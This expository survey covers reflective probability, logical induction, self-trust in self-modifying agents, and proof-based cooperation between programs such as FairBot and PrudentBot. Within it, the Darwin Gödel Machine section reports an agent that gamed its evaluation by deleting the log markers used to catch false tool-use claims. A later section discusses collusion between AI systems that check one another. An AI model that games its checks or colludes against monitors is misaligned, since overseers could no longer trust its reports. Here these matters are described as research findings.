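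The sentence λ, which says that its own probability is below 1, is no longer a problem either. If its probability were below 1, the agent would be certain of this and therefore certain of λ, which is a contradiction. So λ has probability 1. The agent is nevertheless certain that Pr(λ) < 1, as if the probability fell short of 1 by less than any fraction it can name.

To prove that such a function exists, Christiano and his coauthors considered all coherent probability functions that assign probability 1 to the axioms of the base theory. A function is coherent if its probabilities come from a weighting of possible models, with Pr(A) as the total weight of the models where A is true. For each function Q, they collected the coherent functions that assign probability 1 to the statement "a < Pr(A) < b" whenever a < Q(A) < b. A fixed-point theorem from topology guarantees that some function belongs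 to its own collection, which means it assigns probability 1 to every correct statement of this form about its own values. The proof does not show how to calculate this function.

No algorithm can calculate such a function. An algorithm that could approximate all its values to within 0.1 could separate the sentences that PA proves, which have probability 1, from those that PA refutes, which have probability 0, and no algorithm can do that if PA is consistent. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found the same difficulty for probabilities over arithmetic that need not refer to themselves. Several natural definitions give probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, and the most natural way to weaken them gives probabilities that are definable but still not computable. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents a self-referential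 function that an algorithm can compute in the limit, meaning that the algorithm's guesses converge to the right values but nobody can tell how close they are.

The function also satisfies its reflection principle, but the agent cannot accept that principle. Suppose the agent were certain that it is coherent and that the principle holds for all sentences. It could then reason that if Pr(λ) < 1, it would be certain of this and therefore of λ, so Pr(λ) would be 1, a contradiction. It would conclude that Pr(λ) = 1 and therefore that λ is false. But λ does have probability 1, so the agent would be certain of both λ and ¬λ.

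*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the agent cannot even give a positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. This ruled out one hoped-for way to make the system more useful. With a positive probability, the agent could have assumed the principle as if it had learned that the principle was true, then repeated the step to become better at reasoning about itself.

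### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) avoids the problem of computability by requiring coherence only in the limit. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences on day 1, day 2 and so on, while a separate process slowly lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. The probabilities on a given day may contradict one another, but a computer program can calculate them.

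Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.5 means traders can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm meets this condition by combining all such strategies into a single trader and choosing each day's prices so that this trader can gain almost nothing.

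This gives sensible probabilities to claims that nobody has checked yet. For example, if no fast method can predict distant decimal digits of π, the claim that the nth digit is a 7 gets a probability close to 10% for large n. If the price were much higher, a strategy could profit by repeatedly selling shares in these claims.

The same reasoning applies to consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let Cₙ be the sentence "PA has no proof of ⊥ with f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, it proves each Cₙ, but finding the proof may take far longer than n days. If the price of Cₙ on day n stayed below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a strategy could profit by buying these shares and waiting for the proofs. The price of Cₙ on day n therefore approaches $1, which means the algorithm assigns Cₙ a probability close to 1 long before anyone could check it. The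 argument also works for a stronger theory such as ZFC, if it is consistent, because PA can check any particular ZFC proof.

Con(PA) is the claim that all the sentences Cₙ are true for an f that grows without limit, but its price does not converge to $1. If it did, the price of shares in ¬Con(PA) would approach $0, and a strategy could buy more and more of them while spending only a limited amount. PA does not prove Con(PA), so no theorem would ever show that these shares are worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues count as profit what a strategy's shares could still be worth given the theorems proved so far, and this amount would grow without limit. The price of Con(PA) therefore converges to a value below $1, though not necessarily close to it. The same argument applied to shares in Con(PA) shows that this value is above $0 if PA does not refute Con(PA).

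Logical inductors also trust their own later probabilities. Suppose that on day n, an agent considers the probability it will give to A on a later day m. Roughly, for any p,

Prₙ(A, given that Prₘ(A) > p) is at least p.

This is a probabilistic counterpart of □A → A. It holds only approximately, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

It also requires some vagueness about what Prₘ(A) is. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why, using a liar sentence. Let A be "On day m, the probability of A will be below 0.5". If the agent learned on day n that this probability will be above 0.5, it would know that A is false and should give A a probability of 0, even though its probability for A on day m will be above 0.5. The exact theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp condition Prₘ(A) > p with a gradual one. Values just above p count very little, and a value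 counts fully only when it exceeds p by some margin. On late enough days, the probability of the liar sentence is so close to 0.5 that it hardly counts.

When A is ⊥, self-trust implies that the agent does not expect to become confident in a falsehood. If it gave a substantial probability to "On day m, I will give ⊥ a probability above 0.9", it would also have to give ⊥ a substantial probability now. On late enough days, it gives ⊥ a probability close to 0, so it must also give that statement a low probability. This resembles a belief in one's own consistency, but it concerns a particular future day and never reaches certainty.

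All these guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities and that it uses its resources inefficiently. It also does not choose actions, so it does not solve the problem of the parent and its successor.

### When an agent prefers not to modify itself

Demski prefers probability to proof, for reasons he gives in the project description *Seeking Collaborators*. Trying to prove that every action satisfies some safety condition seems worse to him than studying agents that maximize expected value. He has lost interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability can be strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

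Demski and colleagues define trust as a preference. An agent trusts another agent, which may be its own later self, if it would not choose to modify that agent when given the chance. A design tiles if agents with that design trust their later selves in this sense.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the coin toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads no longer wants to pay, so before the toss it would have had a reason to modify itself. An updateless agent would pay without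 being modified.

UDT 1.1, one of the theory's two versions, chooses a complete policy at once, meaning an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, so that a policy's expected value depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Then, for any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour directly and is equally good. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

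This result is easy to prove, but it has little bearing on trust, because a single calculation fixes all the decisions in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had required that a parent be able to trust its successor without predicting what it will do. UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, because an agent using it chooses an action separately for each observation. But the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press either a red or a green button on two occasions. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now.

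The main theorem is about UDT 1.0 and has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action forces the agent to take one particular action after one other observation. The forced action is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying oneself to take an action is worth exactly as much as pretending to make the modification and taking that action anyway.
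- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for the other observation. The agent expects at least as much from knowing that its other self will take "whatever belongs to the best pair" as from knowing which action that is.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the action its other self considers best also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it always takes the action that it considers best.

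The theorem states that under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The proof compares expected values:

1. By fairness, a self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it while the other self takes the forced action anyway.
2. This pair of actions is worth at most as much as the best pair whose action for now is not a self-modification.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth at most as much as the best action now, given that the other self does its part of the best pair.
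4. By action coordination, the other self does its part if it does what it considers best.
5. The agent is already certain that its other self will do this. So the self-modification is worth at most as much as the best action that leaves the agent unchanged.

The agent trusts its other self because it knows how that self decides, without knowing which action it will take. Unlike the parent in the tiling model, the agent doesn't have to prove that everything its successor proves is true. But faith in joint argmax plays a similar role, and Demski and colleagues assume it without showing how an agent could justify it. They compare this faith to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

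They call their results "mathematical sketches" and list several other weaknesses. The agent's expectations have to refer to its own expectations, and the proof does not work out how to do this without contradiction. Using the function of Christiano and his coauthors would help, but it is uncomputable. The self-modification theorem does not cover a successor that reasons faster or uses better evidence, which are the changes a self-improving agent would want most. If modifying itself and staying the same are equally good, the agent could still modify itself.

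Demski and colleagues want to replace the agent's ideal probabilities with those of a logical inductor. But an updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost arbitrary. The agent would also need probabilities for its possible future states of belief, but the sentences describing those states are too long for the inductor to have assigned them probabilities yet. A construction by Sam Eisenstat addresses the second problem. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that further conditions would make a tiling theorem possible.

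### An attempt to remove logical omniscience

An unreviewed manuscript from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to prove the theorem for agents that learn the values of their actions from experience. It allows the assumption of faith in joint argmax to be wrong by ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, so the agent's preference for a self-modification is at most ε. Errors in the assumptions about coordination and the decision procedure add to this bound.

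The manuscript then uses a kind of agent that tests hypotheses of the form "take this action and you will get at least this reward". Under further conditions, both the errors and the preference for self-modification become zero on average over many rounds.

One condition is that an agent's action after one observation provides no evidence about its action after another. An example from the manuscript shows why this matters. Action x is worth 0.9 if the agent does the right thing elsewhere and 0.2 if it doesn't, while y is worth 0.8 or 0.1. So x is better by 0.1 whatever the agent does elsewhere. But if choosing x is a sign that the agent does the wrong thing elsewhere and choosing y is a sign that it does the right thing, x has an expected value of 0.2 and y of 0.8.

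The manuscript offers two ways to do without this condition. The agent can limit itself to situations where its chosen action is best no matter what it does in other situations, though it may then miss the best overall outcome. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently.

The claim to have removed omniscience goes too far, because the argument still relies on conditions that Demski and colleagues proposed only as conjectures. An average of zero still allows occasional rounds in which the agent prefers to modify itself, and a single modification may change it permanently. Trying every combination of actions is also a poor strategy when some are catastrophic.

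### Proof and testing in practice

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new program now is better than continuing to search. The proof uses axioms that describe the machine's hardware, environment, goal and own program. If the axioms are true, every rewrite is an improvement in this sense. But the new program may also rewrite itself whenever it finds a suitable proof, so the machine may have to judge rewrites it cannot foresee, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

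In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. It repeatedly selects an agent from an archive, lets it modify its own code but not the underlying language model, and tests the new version on programming tasks. New versions that can still edit code join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents, since a later improvement may build on them. After 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages.

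Testing avoids Löb's theorem entirely because nobody has to prove that the new agent reasons correctly. The new agent can also be much more capable than its parent. But an agent can improve its test score without fixing the problem being tested. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers in its logs that the researchers used to detect these false claims.

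Knowing what tests can establish matters more as AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Also in September, OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

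Even a properly conducted test gives only limited assurance. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row, so detecting rare failures takes very many tests. The results also apply only to situations like those tested. They provide little evidence about an agent that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, or about tasks that only a more capable successor will attempt. The risk also grows with each generation. If every new version independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw that the tests miss, the chance that at least one of 100 versions has such a flaw is about 63%.

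## Agents that reason about proofs of their own actions

An agent that judges its successors needs □P → P for sentences P that it cannot prove, but by Löb's theorem it cannot prove □P → P for those sentences. A programmer can, however, make □P → P provable by writing an agent that takes an action whenever it finds a proof that it will, with P as the statement that the agent takes that action. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the action. This design can lead agents to cooperate with each other, but it can also lead them to make bad decisions.

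### FairBot

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way both get 0.

Suppose the players are programs that play once and can read each other's source code. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, but it will also defect against a copy with one harmless change. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

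*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. The diagonal lemma allows FairBot's definition to refer to FairBot itself. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

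Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves

p ↔ □p,

so p is a Henkin sentence, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. Two copies of FairBot therefore both find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. Without Löb's theorem, mutual defection would seem just as possible. Cooperation wins because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. If we reverse this, so that a program defects if it proves that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates, the same argument shows that two copies both defect.

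The two programs don't have to be identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of A ∧ B gives a proof of each half, so PA also proves

□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B),

and by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B. The programs can even use different theories, as long as both theories include PA. For example, a FairBot that uses PA + □⊥ and one that uses PA + Con(PA) cooperate with each other, although their theories contradict each other. But the first is easy to exploit, because its theory is unsound. It would cooperate with an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent.

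*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to show that cooperation can be an equilibrium between programs. If both players choose FairBot, each gets 2. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 0, because FairBot then defects too.

### PrudentBot

DefectBot always defects, and PA can prove this. The sentence "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" is therefore equivalent to ⊥ in PA, so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to Con(PA). If PA is consistent, FairBot does defect, but PA cannot prove that it does, although PA + Con(PA) can.

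FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though FairBot would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real defect. Many things can be described as a CooperateBot, including a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but did not. Nobody thinks they should reward the virus by spreading it.

Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of the following hold:

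- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes the second test, as shown above, and this is provable in PA. PrudentBot and FairBot then each cooperate if and only if the other provably cooperates with them, so they both cooperate by the argument for A and B.

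PrudentBot also passes its own second test. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and PA + Con(PA) proves that no such proof exists. So two copies of PrudentBot also cooperate with each other. If the second test used PA instead, both FairBot and PrudentBot would fail it, and PrudentBot would defect against both.

The table shows what the program on the left does against each opponent, assuming that the theories are sound.

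| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

All four are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. A formula of GL can describe such an agent, so the fixed point theorem determines what any two modal agents do against each other, and an algorithm can calculate it.

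PrudentBot's question about DefectBot lets it treat FairBot and CooperateBot differently. Suppose a modal agent X instead considers only how its opponent treats X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X too, so X cannot distinguish the two and must cooperate with both.

No modal agent does best against every opponent. If two modal agents ever act differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues warn against concluding that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because their programs read each other's code with perfect reliability and may need extremely long computations.

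### Proof searches of limited length

If FairBot searches through all proofs and none shows that its opponent cooperates, it never stops. A practical version has to stop after checking all proofs with at most k symbols. Critch (2016) used a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs to show that two such programs can cooperate, even though each seems to need a short proof that the other finds a short proof, and so on. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof with at most k symbols, and let P(k) be a statement about the number k.

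Bounded Löb's theorem states that if T proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) holds for all k above some number, then for all sufficiently large k, P(k) has a proof in T with at most k symbols.

Critch made four assumptions about T:

- T can express every computable function.
- T can write the number k using about log k symbols.
- T allows abbreviations for long expressions.
- If a proof has n symbols, T can verify it with a proof whose length is at most proportional to n.

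The proof is similar to Löb's but uses a second, much smaller limit g, such as (log k)². Let L(k) be a sentence equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof with at most g symbols, then P(k)".

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof with at most g symbols. T can verify that proof and combine the result with L(k) to prove P(k). The new proof is longer, but for large k it still has fewer than k symbols.
2. T can carry out this argument. Together with the hypothesis, it follows that if L(k) has a proof with at most g symbols, then P(k) is true. This is L(k), so T has a single proof that L(k) holds for all large k.
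3. Applying this result to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k, L(k) therefore has a proof with at most g symbols.
4. By step 1, P(k) has a proof with at most k symbols.

If P(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", the hypothesis follows from the program's definition. So the two copies cooperate if k is large enough.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced the assumptions with proofs about a particular theory, PA with added symbols for the two actions, and did not need abbreviations. They also weakened the last assumption, since they could show only that verifying a proof with n symbols takes a number of symbols polynomial in n. This is enough because step 1 verifies only proofs with at most g symbols, and a polynomial in log k is much smaller than k when k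 is large.

They checked their results in Lean, building on Saitou and Noguchi's library. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code, but Lean verifies every proof, so the results do not depend on trusting the models. About 96,000 of those lines prove the bounded form of internal necessitation, the condition that also took the most work in the original theorem.

Duclaux and colleagues also proved that, in their theory, FairBot with limit k (which they call DupocBot) defects against CupodBot, while CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot is the reversed program, which defects if it proves that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in this theory gives another proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it must be the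 one that defects.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proof searches. Its second test requires a proof that the opponent's search failed, which may take more than k symbols. If both of PrudentBot's searches have limit k, two copies cooperate if the second test succeeds and defect if it fails. Success would imply that the theory can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction within about k symbols. Nobody knows whether proofs this short exist. The length of Pudlák's proofs of consistency up to a bound grows polynomially with the bound, so they may be too long. A natural remedy is to give the second search a larger limit, much as the original PrudentBot uses a stronger theory for it.

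Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. When the programs could read each other's code, every population ended up cooperating fully. When they had only partial information about their opponent, full cooperation usually appeared suddenly once they had enough information. In one setting, when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 48% every population reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a possible danger for AI safety methods in which AI systems check one another, because cooperation between those systems would be collusion. But their programs are much simpler than neural networks, and the simulations assume that tests like PrudentBot's second one fail.

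### Payor's lemma

James Payor found another way to prove cooperation:

**Payor's lemma.** If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that it cooperates if it provably cooperates. The hypothesis is then that the group cooperates if it is provably trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

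1. x → (□x → x), by propositional logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

To use the lemma, each member of the group cooperates if it proves □x → x. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that the resulting proofs are about three times as efficient as those that use Löb's theorem.

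The change does not affect the behavior of agents that use PA. By the formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so these agents cooperate exactly when they can prove x. Payor's lemma has the advantage of needing neither the diagonal lemma nor internal necessitation. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that it holds in every normal modal logic, meaning any modal logic with necessitation and distribution.

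Line 2 needs only a weaker condition than distribution, namely that if T proves A → B, then it also proves □A → □B. Reading □ as "has a probability of at least 99%" can satisfy this condition, because B is at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Payor's lemma can therefore hold for probabilities even though Löb's theorem fails for them. *Comparing Payor & Löb* also considers Payor's lemma more promising for probabilities, and objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem depends too much on the strength of each agent's theory. But an agent that cooperates because of a high probability can be wrong about its opponent, so it lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

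### The five-and-ten problem

A proof that makes its own conclusion true can also lead to a bad decision. The program DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects against every opponent if its search limit is large enough, contrary to an earlier claim by Critch and two coauthors that it cooperates with CooperateBot. A proof of the implication makes DIMCID defect, and the implication is then true because its "if" part is false. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

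The five-and-ten problem is a simpler example. An agent can take either five dollars or ten dollars. It knows its own program and uses PA to prove what each action is worth. Let P be the sentence

"If the agent takes ten dollars, it gets nothing."

Suppose the agent looks for a proof of P before it considers any other value for the ten dollars. If it finds one, it takes the five dollars, and otherwise it takes the ten. PA can then reason as follows:

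1. Assume □P. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the five dollars.
2. So the agent does not take the ten dollars, which makes P true.

PA therefore proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

The proof is valid, and PA can remain sound. PA also proves "if the agent takes ten dollars, it gets ten dollars". Both this implication and P are true because the agent doesn't take the ten dollars. The agent mistakenly treats P as a fact about what would happen if it did.

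One remedy is for the agent to look for proofs of good outcomes first. It then finds the proof that taking ten dollars gives it ten dollars, and takes the ten. If it instead found a proof that taking five dollars gives it ten, it would take the five and receive only five, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound theory therefore has no such proof. This remedy works only if the agent can prove that some action has a good outcome.

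In another remedy, known as playing chicken, the agent's first rule is to take any action that PA proves it will not take. If PA proved P, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten dollars, because taking them is worth ten. The agent would then take them and get ten, making P false, so PA does not prove P if it is sound. If the agent's search is limited, it must still be long enough to find the proof that the agent won't take the ten dollars, which may be longer than the proof of P.

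One could also use proof lengths to decide which implications correctly describe what an action would lead to. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where such a rule fails. The agent in the example takes a certain action if its theory is inconsistent, and then gets nothing. The rule assigns the action a value of 0, although one would expect it to be worth 10.

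### The troll bridge problem

In *Troll Bridge*, an agent that reasons in PA can cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the outcome is worth −10. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing is worth 10, or at least 0.

If PA is consistent, the bridge is safe, but the agent doesn't cross. Let P be "if the agent crosses, the outcome is worth −10". PA can reason as follows:

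1. Assume □P, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing is worth at least 0. Together with the proof of P, this gives a proof that the agent does not cross.
3. But the agent does cross after finding a proof, and PA can verify this by calculation. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the outcome is worth −10.

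So PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing is worth at least 0, so the agent does not cross.

Limiting the length of the agent's proofs does not prevent this. The four steps still work, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that P has a proof within the limit if the limit is large enough.

The remedies for the five-and-ten problem also fail here. Looking for good outcomes first doesn't help, because the agent cannot prove that crossing has one. An agent that plays chicken may also cross because PA proves that it won't. PA can then verify that the agent crosses, so PA is inconsistent in this case too, and the argument still leads to P.

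An agent that uses PA + Con(PA) can prove that the bridge is safe, as long as the troll checks only PA. If the troll checks the agent's own theory, the problem returns, and the agent needs an even stronger theory.

An agent that uses probabilities may cross without a proof because it considers PA very likely to be consistent. But suppose it would always expect −10 from crossing if it could find a proof of P. Crossing despite such a proof would then mean that its reasoning had failed. If the troll blows up the bridge when this happens, a similar argument applies whenever Löb's theorem holds for what the agent can prove. Whether it applies to a logical inductor depends on details such as how quickly the probabilities respond to a new proof.

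The agent's decision is also defensible. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worth at least 0, and PA proves this only if PA is inconsistent. So whenever this agent crosses, the bridge does blow up. But the agent's choice does not affect whether PA is consistent. A designer who believes that PA is consistent would want the agent to cross, and could program it to cross without requiring a proof. The troll would then not blow up the bridge.
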